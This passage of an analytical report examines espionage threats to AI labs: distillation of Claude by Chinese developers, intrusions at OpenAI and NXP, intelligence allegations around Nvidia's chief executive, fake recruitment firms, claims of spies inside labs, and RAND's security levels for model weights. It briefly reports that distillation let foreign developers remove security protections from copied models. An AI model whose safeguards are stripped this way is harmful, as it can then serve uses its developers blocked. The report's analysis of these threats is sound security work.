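Three companies making similar claims is better evidence than one, but all three compete with the companies they accuse, and they control the account records. Resellers also make attribution harder, since an account's registered user may not be the company that wants the answers. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the student models gained, because that depends on the ability in question and on how well the Chinese developers used the data. Just Security considers it an open question whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets.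 It also draws a comparison that is awkward for American labs, which trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, released a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals but let their makers sell something similar more cheaply. He also wrote that the campaigns let foreign developers remove security protections. The newspaper describes the entities as "cracking into" American networks, which blurs the difference between breaking into a network and using a public service. As the labs describe it, the users may have lied about who they were, but they received the same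 kind of answers that any customer could get.

China's commerce ministry rejected the broader charge, that the country's AI relies on stolen secrets, when it protested against the sanctions over Ding's case.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have started to help each other detect distillation. They announced on 6 April 2026 that they would share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, explains how competition law makes this difficult. American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, but made an exception for business details that might affect prices. Evidence of distillation consists largely of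 records of what users do, so companies fear prosecution if they exchange too much of it. The Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about threats to AI in July 2025, but a senior official said in February 2026 that there was no timetable for it.

Sharing information would also help labs detect break-ins. Fox-IT discovered the intruders at NXP while investigating a break-in at an airline. A hacker who attacks several labs may make a mistake at only one of them, which could then warn the others.

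### Ability without intentions

A student model can learn only what appears in the teacher model's answers. Those answers depend on the developer's training data and instructions, and the developer has no reason to put executives' private plans in either. If someone asked Claude when Anthropic meant to strike a deal with the government, it would reply with public information or a guess. After 16 million exchanges, a student might write much better code, but its owners would know no more about what Anthropic's board was thinking.

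A distiller learns how good the released model is, as any paying customer does, but learns nothing about a stronger model that the company has kept to itself. Leaders who held back their best system for a decisive use would therefore also keep it from distillers. A rival could not safely take a delayed or restricted release as a sign of such a plan, because a lab that fears distillation has a commercial reason to do the same.

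By contrast, a spy with a stolen account could ask an internal assistant about meetings, drafts and travel, and get answers based on real records. Alfozan allegedly questioned such an assistant about visitors.

A company that distills a rival's model by querying it millions of times also gives the rival a fairly detailed picture of its own research priorities. Anthropic could tell from the requests that MiniMax wanted help with programming and that DeepSeek wanted a grader, much as an intruder in the CIA's open-source system could learn what interested the agency's analysts.

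### What the outsiders could read

The cases differ more in what outsiders could read than in how they got access.

| Case | What outsiders read or copied | Time before discovery | Basis for naming a culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | At most about four months | OpenAI's belief that it was a private individual |
| OpenAI phishing, 2024 | Nothing from work accounts, according to OpenAI | Blocked; an outside tip revealed it | Type of malicious software, traces of Chinese, an unnamed source |
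| NXP, 2017–2020 | Chip designs and employees' email | More than two years | Overlap with other Chimera intrusions |
| Taiwanese chip firm, 2018–2019 | Apparently chip documents, source code and a project roadmap | More than 13 months | Similar methods in earlier attacks |
| CIA open-source system, 2026 | Unclassified material; details unclear | Unclear | Unnamed officials |
| Distillation of Claude, disclosed in 2026 | Answers to more than 16 million requests | Unclear | Anthropic's analysis of its own service |

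The hackers' access to email at NXP comes closest to what a rival would need to follow a company's plans. People use email to arrange meetings, pass on decisions and argue about them, and the dates and recipients are informative even when the text is guarded. A run of messages among a chief executive, a general and a few lawyers would suggest something unusual. The hackers at NXP also came back every few weeks, and similar repeated access to the email of a lab's executives would let a rival follow a plan's timing.

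It is unclear whose email the hackers read. Since they were also after chip designs, they may have been most interested in engineers, whose messages would reveal a board's plans only indirectly. They might also have used the messages just to find out which designs were worth stealing. The case shows that a group can read staff email for years, but not that this group learned, or even wanted to learn, the leaders' plans.

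A board would be wise to keep its plan out of email altogether, but the people who carry out the plan need instructions, and those who were absent when the board decided on it need to be told. Keeping everything off the network also slows the work, and a plan that relies on a lead of a few months leaves little room for delay. The more people the plan involves, the more likely it is that one of them will write something down.

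A rival would learn little about a lab's plans from stolen model weights. Its engineers could run the model to measure its capabilities. If they already knew that the lab's leaders meant to act once a system reached a certain level, those measurements would help them judge the timing. Without that knowledge, they would have no better idea of what the lab planned to do with its own copy.

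## The allegations about Nvidia's former chief executive

American officials have claimed that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), had a source close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. Such a source may hear a company's plans without secretly recording conversations or opening files. Huang had an extramarital relationship with the then chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. He acknowledged the relationship, denied wrongdoing and resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia announced his reinstatement 11 days later, so he is chief executive again. The evidence against the Megaspeed executive is mostly classified, and officials who know it disagree about what it proves.

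### A memo that outsiders cannot read

The New York Times first reported the allegation on 29 October, writing that US intelligence officials believed the Megaspeed executive had been passing information to Beijing, according to *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline by the news agency AFP. That spring, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen the drafting of a classified memo about the relationship. Officials briefed President Trump on their concerns at least twice, according to Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report.

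Press accounts of the memo differ. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations*, HeadTopics' summary of other outlets' reporting, says the memo contains intelligence that the MSS had recruited her to target Huang. Another Journal article, also carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the memo warned of a possible compromise but did not definitively call her a spy with orders to collect intelligence on him. The Washington Post reported that Rubio had worked from a CIA report and stated its findings more categorically, according to UNN's *Nvidia chief loses position after Rubio memo to Trump*.

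The public therefore has newspaper descriptions of a memo that summarised a CIA report, which itself summarised secret sources. Qualifications could have been lost at any step. The Post also quoted a source who said that officials wanted to destroy Huang's influence over the president. Huang had argued for selling more chips to China, and some officials wanted tighter limits. Their motive is a good reason to want the CIA's own wording, though it does not make the intelligence false.

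Rubio told Trump about the intelligence in May, aboard Air Force One on the way to China, according to *Nvidia fallout casts a long shadow over Trump-Xi meeting in China* (Rogers, 2026). Huang was also on the trip. Trump later said he did not recall the briefing.

### What officials told Congress

On 24 November officials from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed congressional staff in secret. People familiar with the discussion told the Journal that the officials had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed the Megaspeed executive to spy on Huang, and thought the relationship might have been genuine. But the officials said that the MSS had approached her for information, which Chinese law allows it to demand, and that she was in contact with it during the relationship. They knew of nothing significant that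 she had passed on. They described a man close to her as an MSS asset who was often in touch with the agency.

The briefing was only a broad overview. According to New York Times reporting relayed by ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*, the officials did not share Rubio's memo or some of the most sensitive intelligence, and they did not rule out that she had passed information after the relationship began. Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026) quotes the Times as reporting that the officials still did not fully understand her role.

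The disagreement is partly about what counts as spying. Some officials say passing any information to China makes her a spy. Others consider her links circumstantial, because Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with the security services.

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) gives the version most favourable to her. The article, from China's state news agency, reports an FBI assessment that US intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence, but omits her contact with the MSS. It also reports the CIA's position that the available intelligence does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China. That position may not cover a chief executive's private view of what the company will do next year, which a foreign government might want even if it is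 not national security information.

### Inquiries in Washington, Singapore and at Nvidia

Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a Chinese spy. Ten days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, confirmed that the government was looking into her and Megaspeed and asked people to let the investigation play out. According to The Straits Times' *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*, Clayton spoke mostly about chips, which he called "the jewel" that everybody wants.

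The Justice Department's known investigations also concern chips. She features in two of them, one into the alleged diversion of Nvidia hardware by Megaspeed and one into alleged diversion by Super Micro. Even if Megaspeed were proven to have broken export controls, that would not show whether its former chief had learned anything from Huang or told anyone.

Singapore investigated her before the story became public, and seized her passport in 2025 while looking into matters that included server purchases. In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to establish offences over possibly inaccurate declarations, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says He Never Received a 'Defensive Intelligence Briefing'*. They still gave her a warning and barred her from re-entering the country. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage,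 so the decision is not evidence for or against that allegation.

Nvidia's board announced its own inquiry on 8 November, after Huang acknowledged the relationship. Within a week, the company said it had found no information suggesting that its secrets had reached China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sex and secrets* (2026). Like OpenAI's early finding about its own files, Nvidia's finding could not cover private conversations.

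The board voted unanimously to bring Huang back after hearing from senior government officials. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the directors. Trump told the board that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, according to The Standard's *AI and spies*. Democrats and some Republicans objected that neither the government nor the board had finished investigating. The board is continuing its inquiry with help from independent lawyers.

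### The denials

China's foreign ministry rejected the allegations on 9 November as "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". Beijing later accused Washington of using spying claims as a pretext for a technological blockade.

Huang told House lawmakers on 1 December that he had not believed the Megaspeed executive was a spy, and did not believe he had given her confidential information. He said the government had never given him a defensive briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. If that is right, the president knew of the suspicion for months while Huang, who was best placed to limit the damage, did not.

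Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the relationship had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). He had not disclosed it to his board or the government. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel had contradicted him in separate testimony the day before.

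Senators intend to subpoena Nvidia's directors. But Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the committee from January, said in her opening statement that the main questions were about chip sales, not the relationship (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The hearings may therefore settle more about export controls than about espionage.

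### Why a spy might want a leader's opinions

Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, says the MSS comes from a tradition of "getting inside the adversary's decision making" and shaping what the adversary does. In remarks to the New York Post, relayed in Rediff's *How China's Spies Operate*, he adds that intelligence exists to support decisions, not to collect classified material. By that standard, a chief executive is more useful for his judgement than for documents. He may never open a chip design file that an engineer could supply, but he knows which customers he will favour, what restrictions he would accept and what he means to ask the president for.

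Calder Walton, a historian of espionage at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that such a relationship may produce "useful gossip" without any classified documents. Julie Wheelwright, a historian who has written a book on Mata Hari, said that someone close to a target can report on his personality and weaknesses and get into his private rooms. An intelligence service can use that knowledge to predict what a leader will do or to put pressure on him.

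American officials allege that the MSS recruited the Megaspeed executive to gather information about Huang and to influence his feelings about selling chips to China, according to GZERO Media's *The honeypot scandals that went down in the history books*. Huang was worth influencing because he had helped shape Trump's views on technological competition with China. He also sat at the head table when Trump gave a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September. A confidante might have learned about Washington's intentions as well as Nvidia's.

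She might also have learned about the AI labs. Nvidia is not a leading developer of frontier models, but its chief executive presumably knows roughly how many chips each large customer has ordered and when they will arrive. A lab's expansion plans could therefore leak through its supplier even if its own executives kept them secret.

*China's Jensen Huang Caper*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that Beijing had little reason to risk an operation that American intelligence would easily notice, because Huang was already vocally in favour of selling advanced chips to China. This is a good argument against an elaborate plot to discover his opinions, but a weaker one against a smaller effort to learn what he kept to himself, such as how far he would compromise or what officials had told him.

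Leaders' companions can also obtain more than gossip. In one Cold War case, the Los Angeles Times recounts, an East German agent seduced a civil servant, who for 12 years gave him NATO policy documents recording what the alliance intended to do. It is the clearest example in this history of a personal relationship exposing plans over a long period, though the woman had direct access to the documents. Walton cautions that famous successes are a poor guide to how often the method fails, and that sleeping with someone is not the same as running them as a dependable source.

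### Recruited, approached or merely in touch

The public evidence fits at least three accounts. The MSS may have recruited the Megaspeed executive and directed her towards Huang. It may instead have noticed a genuine relationship and asked her to report on it. Or she may have given the agency only the routine answers it expects from many Chinese businesspeople.

The November briefing counts against the idea that she began the relationship on orders, but the MSS could still have approached her later, and doing so would have been easy. Analysts told the Journal that the MSS could hardly have missed a Chinese businesswoman with direct access to Huang, particularly since she had posted photographs of the two of them on WeChat. Clément Renault, a French defence researcher, says in NDTV's *Sex, Lies And Spy's Oldest Trick* that she was perfectly placed to make contact because her company did business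 with Nvidia. But the same job gave her an ordinary reason to know him, so her position shows only that she had the opportunity.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 could help test whether confidential information passed between them, because the relationship was under way and she was still running the company. Huang testified that the general counsel had told him of the ban and that he did not recall discussing it with her, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Messages showing that she knew of the decision before Nvidia told Megaspeed would establish a leak to a customer, but not to Beijing. To establish a leak to Beijing, investigators would need her communications with the MSS, which may be among the material that the agencies are keeping secret.

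Walton himself applies a stricter test, asking who was directing whom, what access the person gained and what information she passed on. Officials have partly answered the question about access, but no public evidence settles the other two.

### If the claim is true, and if it is false

If she did pass on what Huang told her, document controls would not have stopped her, and Nvidia would have had no upload log or hidden recorder to find. She would also have had access to him for more than a year. Even if Huang had carefully avoided discussing business with her, she might have inferred a good deal about his intentions from when he travelled, whom he called and what worried him.

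This applies to any frontier lab leader with a spouse, a close friend or a doctor. That does not mean these spouses, friends and doctors are likely to be spies. A company cannot reasonably monitor its chief executive's home, and a board that tried would drive away good leaders and learn things that are none of its business.

Even if the claim is false, a leak of secret suspicions helped push out the head of one of the world's largest companies two weeks after the first report. The leak's effect is hard to isolate, because Huang had concealed a relationship with a customer's chief executive, and reports of another with an Nvidia executive had followed. A board might have removed him for those reasons even if China had never come up. Trump said that Huang should have resigned if the woman was a spy and that "perhaps it would be different" if she was not, but nobody had determined at the time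 which was true.

A rival state could exploit that uncertainty without learning any of a lab's plans, simply by contacting someone close to the lab's leader and letting American intelligence notice. According to the column in Hindustan Times, authoritarian states often want confusion more than information. Nothing public suggests that Beijing intended this outcome, and Nvidia's quick reversal limited its effect. But a lab could lose its leader for weeks at a critical point in a secret project.

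Walton recommends that organisations make it easy to report an approach or a mistake early, before anyone can use the fear of exposure as leverage. Huang's case may have made early reporting harder. A chief executive who has seen a colleague lose his job over a suspicion has more reason to hide an awkward friendship, and a foreign service has more to threaten him with.

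## Official warnings about recruitment, and claims of spies inside the labs

The intelligence about the Megaspeed executive became public only through a leak. Agencies talk more freely about how foreign services find sources, usually to warn potential targets. Most of these warnings are for officials with security clearances, though some now mention AI. One former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic has claimed that Chinese spies are already inside both companies.

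### Consulting firms that did not exist

On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites that advertised sham consulting companies. According to the Justice Department, the people behind the sites had been creating them since November 2023, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They advertised on job platforms for current and former employees of the US government and armed forces, offering jobs such as "Senior Analyst". They paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed recruits for "exclusive" or "insider" information. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the work look respectable.

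A week earlier the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a bulletin about the same technique. It warned that Chinese military intelligence was advertising fake jobs for foreign policy and defence analysts in the name of private firms or think tanks, according to AP's *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (2026). The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center had already warned of the technique in a short film in September 2020, and Reuters reported in March 2025 that a similar network was trying to recruit federal employees whom the Trump administration had just dismissed, according to Kyabram Free Press' *FBI seizes websites tied to alleged China intelligence*.

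Investigators found the websites with the help of reports from people who noticed something odd, such as payment in cryptocurrency. Those reports are good evidence that the scheme existed, but the public evidence that China's government ran it is thinner. FBI officials say that it did, and the advertised topics would have interested Beijing. But the operators deny that any foreign government was involved, and the crimes in the FBI's affidavit (bribing officials, identity theft and money laundering) could be committed without one. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely fabricated".

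FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) describes the seized websites as part of a broader Chinese effort to reach Americans through professional networking sites, and notes that the operators had recruits write national security assessments. An intelligence service could use the same technique to learn a company's plans. A lab's former policy adviser could write ten pages from memory on what the lab will probably ask of the White House next year, and might not think of it as spying.

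Officials described the targets as people with access to sensitive government information, not lab employees. But some officials who deal with the labs have such access, and they would know the government's side of any joint plan.

### Counting approaches

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has published one of the few figures on how often spies try to recruit people online. In 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, told a Five Eyes summit in California that spies had made more than 20,000 covert approaches through sites such as LinkedIn. He named AI among the fields most at risk and said spies increasingly wanted secrets from promising start-ups, according to *UK accuses China of widespread industrial espionage*, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

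McCallum's figure is evidence that Chinese intelligence uses this method on a large scale, but not of how often it succeeds. He was counting first contacts, over a period he did not specify. Chinese intelligence would have gained two sources if one approach in 10,000 succeeded, and 200 if one in 100 did. MI5 would struggle to tell which rate is closer to the truth, because it hears mainly from people who recognised the approach as recruitment, and people who took the money have good reason to keep quiet.

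Counts of investigations and arrests have a similar weakness. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said at the same summit that the bureau had more than 2,000 active investigations into alleged Chinese espionage, but an investigation can clear its subject. In July 2026 the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53 per cent increase in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). Arrests can rise because there are more spies or because more agents are looking for them.

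On 30 September 2026, MI5 named a specific organisation, the China General Technology Research Institute. It said the institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS and existed mainly to fund research that would improve the ministry's technical means of spying. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reported that more than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, on topics including AI, cybersecurity and hiding messages inside other data.

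Universities can check part of this warning against their own records, so it is stronger evidence than a general alert about fake recruiters, though the institute's link to the ministry is still MI5's judgement. MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith, but said that anyone who continued would risk prosecution under the National Security Act 2023. The institute could pay for the research it wanted, so no academic had to steal anything. Talent programmes, like the one Ding applied to, are another way for a state to obtain expertise without secretly recruiting anyone. Both methods bring in technical knowledge but would tell a government little about what an American company's board had decided.

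### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026 the US House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing on Confronting the Next Generation* (2026) describes the hearing as part of a year-long review of how well the intelligence agencies have adapted. The witnesses were H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term; Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush; Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI; and Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

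Cilluffo argued that a Chinese intelligence officer today would be "looking at frontier model companies" as well as government secrets, so counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies) could no longer concentrate on protecting the government. McMaster said this work had "lagged way behind". After 2001 the agencies had moved resources to counterterrorism and away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Jones said many individual states were poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying. Buchanan thought AI would change how agencies detect human spies, because it allows kinds of analysis that people cannot do.

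Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which reports these remarks, also says that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework. By contrast, recent executive orders on quantum computing give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks.

The article's headline is stronger than the quoted testimony. Cilluffo inferred from the technology's value what Chinese intelligence would want, and the article describes no spy found at an AI company. His inference is reasonable, and all four witnesses had held senior posts, but they were speaking as former officials about priorities. The session also covered other dangers, and IANS's *US warned China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat* (2026) mentions terrorism, attacks on infrastructure and foreign influence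 campaigns.

By October 2025 the House Intelligence Committee had advanced a counterintelligence reform by its chairman, Rick Crawford, as part of the annual intelligence bill. The committee's *What They Are Saying U.S. Counterintelligence Reform Cannot Wait* (2025) warned of an intelligence failure on the scale of September 11 if counterintelligence did not become more active and more unified. It also quoted Colin Pascal, a former Army counterintelligence official, who blamed American agencies for failing to act offensively.

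### Who tells whom

According to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026), military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say that help often goes only from companies to the government. Secrecy rules probably explain part of this complaint, because an agency can accept a company's report of a suspicious contact but may be unable to tell the company what it already knows about the person.

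Swan, Haberman and colleagues report in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that an Nvidia spokesman said the company was "confident" the government would tell it if officials considered anyone a threat to American industry. But officials had not warned Huang about the Megaspeed executive. An agency watching a suspected source can learn more by leaving that person in place, so a company may keep talking to someone its government is already monitoring.

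Companies also withhold information. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of its staff forum. In NDTV's *How Chinese Spies Used Sex And Secret Affairs*, former FBI agent LaRae Quy recalled working on a late-1980s case in which the bureau caught a suspected Chinese spy from a Silicon Valley company trying to fly to Beijing with a computer disk. The company would not help prosecute him because it feared bad publicity, and the FBI eventually dropped the case. A lab with a secret plan would have another reason not to report a leak, since an FBI inquiry would expose the plan to more people.

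### Playgrounds, whiteboards and hotel rooms

OpenAI uses a story about a spy at a playground to train its employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried just after Alfozan's arrest. In the story, a stranger who regularly turns up with a child makes small talk with an OpenAI employee and asks about their work. The story is evidence of what the company fears, but not necessarily of something that happened.

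The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited a cleaner or kitchen worker. It warns that outsiders may offer employees money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one of its examples, a foreign intelligence service sent a series of attractive visitors to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

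Much of this advice would protect plans as well as technology. A whiteboard may hold a schedule for the coming year, and small talk about work can reveal which projects a company is hurrying. But the advice is mostly about strangers and offers less protection against a colleague. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells software for detecting insider threats, says firms traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops later. Randy Watt, a security consultant, said, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." Watt offered no data for that ratio, and his firm sells security assessments.

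AI companies have hired thousands of people quickly, and researchers often move between them. xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files. Even people who take no files remember their last employer's plans, so a foreign intelligence service with one source at one lab might learn some of the plans of several labs.

### Following employees in Palo Alto

In November 2026 prosecutors in Northern California announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian, for interstate stalking, fraud involving identity documents, and acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. They say the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him to watch the staff of a Palo Alto defence and technology company that supports Ukraine. The case has not gone to trial.

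The Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* sets out the allegations. D'iu crossed the border from Mexico in the summer with a smuggler's help. His handlers told him the work was for "the Motherland" and sent him to a coffee shop near the company's office to photograph employees' laptop screens. On 3 September he followed a woman who worked there for nearly 30 miles, until she rang the police and drove to a police station. FBI agents who searched his home in October found a notebook with ten addresses that matched employees, as well as profiles of at least three employees that listed relatives' names and assessed each person's strengths and weaknesses.

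If prosecutors can prove this, the link to a government will be far more direct than in Ding's case, where nobody alleged that an official had given him orders. Russia's aim is less clear. Photographs of screens suggest an interest in the company's information, and notes on people's weaknesses could help a recruiter. But Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said the aim was to "target and harass" employees because of the company's work for Ukraine, and home addresses would also help with that.

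The company attracted attention because of its part in a war. A lab that a rival government believed to be preparing a decisive use of AI might attract the same kind of attention, starting with executives who work on laptops in public. The alleged operation was clumsy enough for its target to notice within one drive, but a more careful observer who never left the coffee shop might have gone unnoticed.

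### "90 per cent"

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of racing to build self-improving AI without adequately addressing its dangers. In an interview on the PBD podcast, published by 10 October, he said that China already had spies in both companies. Asked by the host, Patrick Bet-David, how sure he was, he said 90 per cent.

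Coxon gave no evidence, as UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* points out. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons. He said people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, although he considered the matter serious. He named nobody. When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not think Chen was a spy. He also said he did not want a witch hunt.

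A pretraining researcher would know what security checks he had gone through, how much of the code and research his colleagues could open, and what people said at lunch. He would probably not know the results of internal investigations, which companies share with few people, or anything the FBI had learned. Coxon admitted that he was not a specialist in security procedures. His 90 per cent figure is best read as a guess by someone who knew how easy spying would be but knew much less about whether anyone was doing it.

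Coxon's guess is also less extreme than it sounds. If a company has 3,000 employees, each with the same independent chance of being a spy, an individual chance of about one in 1,300 is enough to make it 90 per cent likely that at least one is a spy. Coxon could therefore be right even if nearly all his former colleagues were innocent. But nobody knows the individual chance, and if it were one in 30,000, the company would have only about a 10 per cent chance of employing a spy. The probability also depends on whether "spy" includes an employee who only answers questions when a security officer calls their parents' home.

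Coxon's claim supports his argument that the labs should slow down. He said an American lead was worth little because China could steal the advances behind it and catch up. That gives him a motive to believe in spies, though it does not make him wrong. His concern was stolen technology, not the executives' plans.

Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the statement irresponsible. Antena 3, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that such claims worry people at the labs because many employees there are Chinese. According to the think tank MacroPolo, researchers from China made up 38 per cent of top AI specialists working in the United States, compared with 37 per cent for Americans. Antena 3 presents the 38 per cent as the share of Chinese employees at the labs, but MacroPolo counted leading specialists across the country.

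Coxon proposed stricter vetting. He said the companies did not run background checks on staff who worked on what might be "superweapon" technology. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he also favoured hiring rules like those in the aerospace industry, though Infobae notes that he did not specify any procedures. He thought a ban on Chinese citizens would probably come, which he called a little sad because they were his friends.

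### The cost of suspicion

Victor Shih, who directs a centre on China at the University of California, San Diego, says that corporate security used to be much too lax but that the United States now risks a witch hunt. In the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California. 'They will try anything'* (2026), he reports that many Chinese people at Californian companies feel targeted, and that some believe they have missed promotions because of suspicion. He thinks the worst result would be for innocent scientists to move to China and develop technology that replaces America's. He recommends rules that protect company secrets without regard to race or nationality. After the Nvidia allegations, KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026) described similar worries.

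The same Los Angeles Times article includes a software engineer at Google, presumably Ding, in its list of Chinese spies in California, although a judge had acquitted him of economic espionage almost three months earlier.

Many people's fears go back to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that began in Trump's first term and ended in 2022. The FBI followed Anming Hu, an academic at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years. He lost his job before he was tried, and a judge acquitted him after a mistrial. According to *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026), agents had relied on a poor machine translation from Chinese. The university took him back in 2022.

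Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, came under investigation after a visiting scholar, who was in a dispute with him over the authorship of a paper, anonymously accused him of being a spy. Tao was still fighting for his job in 2026 despite his acquittal, according to HeadTopics, which reprints more of Wilkins's article. Wilkins claims that the Initiative led to spying allegations against hundreds of Chinese American academics, but this loose total may not distinguish criminal charges from other inquiries. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, raised concerns about nearly 250 scientists. Few of them faced charges, but more than one in five temporarily lost the right to apply for new federal grants.

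Failed prosecutions show that investigators made serious mistakes, often in cases about paperwork on foreign ties rather than stolen secrets. They do not show that there were few spies, because a real spy may leave too little evidence for a trial. The mistakes can also make real spies harder to catch by discouraging people from reporting recruitment attempts. The FBI learned of the fake consulting firms because recruits came forward, but a Chinese-born engineer who expects to lose his job for reporting a strange message has good reason to delete it. Labs that want to hear about recruitment attempts need employees to believe that reporting them is safe.

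William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied Chinese efforts to acquire technology and take the threat seriously. But in CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), they argue that responses must rest on evidence. In their view, neither the Nvidia allegations nor local opposition to data centres, which some people have linked to Chinese influence, is evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

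### Beijing's accusations

China's government denies almost all of these accusations and makes similar ones of its own. In January 2024 it accused Britain of recruiting the head of a foreign consultancy. That June it said that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had recruited a couple who worked for a central state agency and had received secrets from them for several years in return for trips, hotel rooms and money. In the summer of 2023 the MSS opened a public channel on the messaging service WeChat, where it publishes comics and advice on how to avoid becoming a target. Semafor's *China accuses UK of recruiting government officials as spies* (2024) reports that analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argued that these warnings also spread propaganda. Outsiders can rarely test China's accusations, because Chinese courts usually try espionage cases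 in secret.

Some of the suspicion is well founded. The CIA doubled its China budget in the three years to 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported. It was partly rebuilding its network of sources after Beijing arrested or executed almost two dozen suspected American spies in the early 2010s. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that the losses left Washington with "no real insight into leadership plans and intentions in China at all". American satellite and electronic surveillance had continued throughout, so on this account human sources had provided information that surveillance could not. China protected its leaders' plans by imprisoning and killing suspected spies, which a company in San Francisco cannot do.

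## How well the labs are protected, according to security assessments

Security specialists have tried to grade how well the leading AI labs protect their secrets with locks, software, vetting and rules about who may know what. Nearly all of the grades concern model weights, and only some of the defences assessed would also protect a lab's plans.

### RAND's five levels

The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, most of which attackers had already used.

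Experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely one operation was to succeed against a technology company with ordinary defences. RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible and assigned each defence to the level matching the weakest attackers who could use the method it blocks. Eight methods were feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a lab worried only about criminal gangs could ignore them.

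| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, strict remote-work rules |
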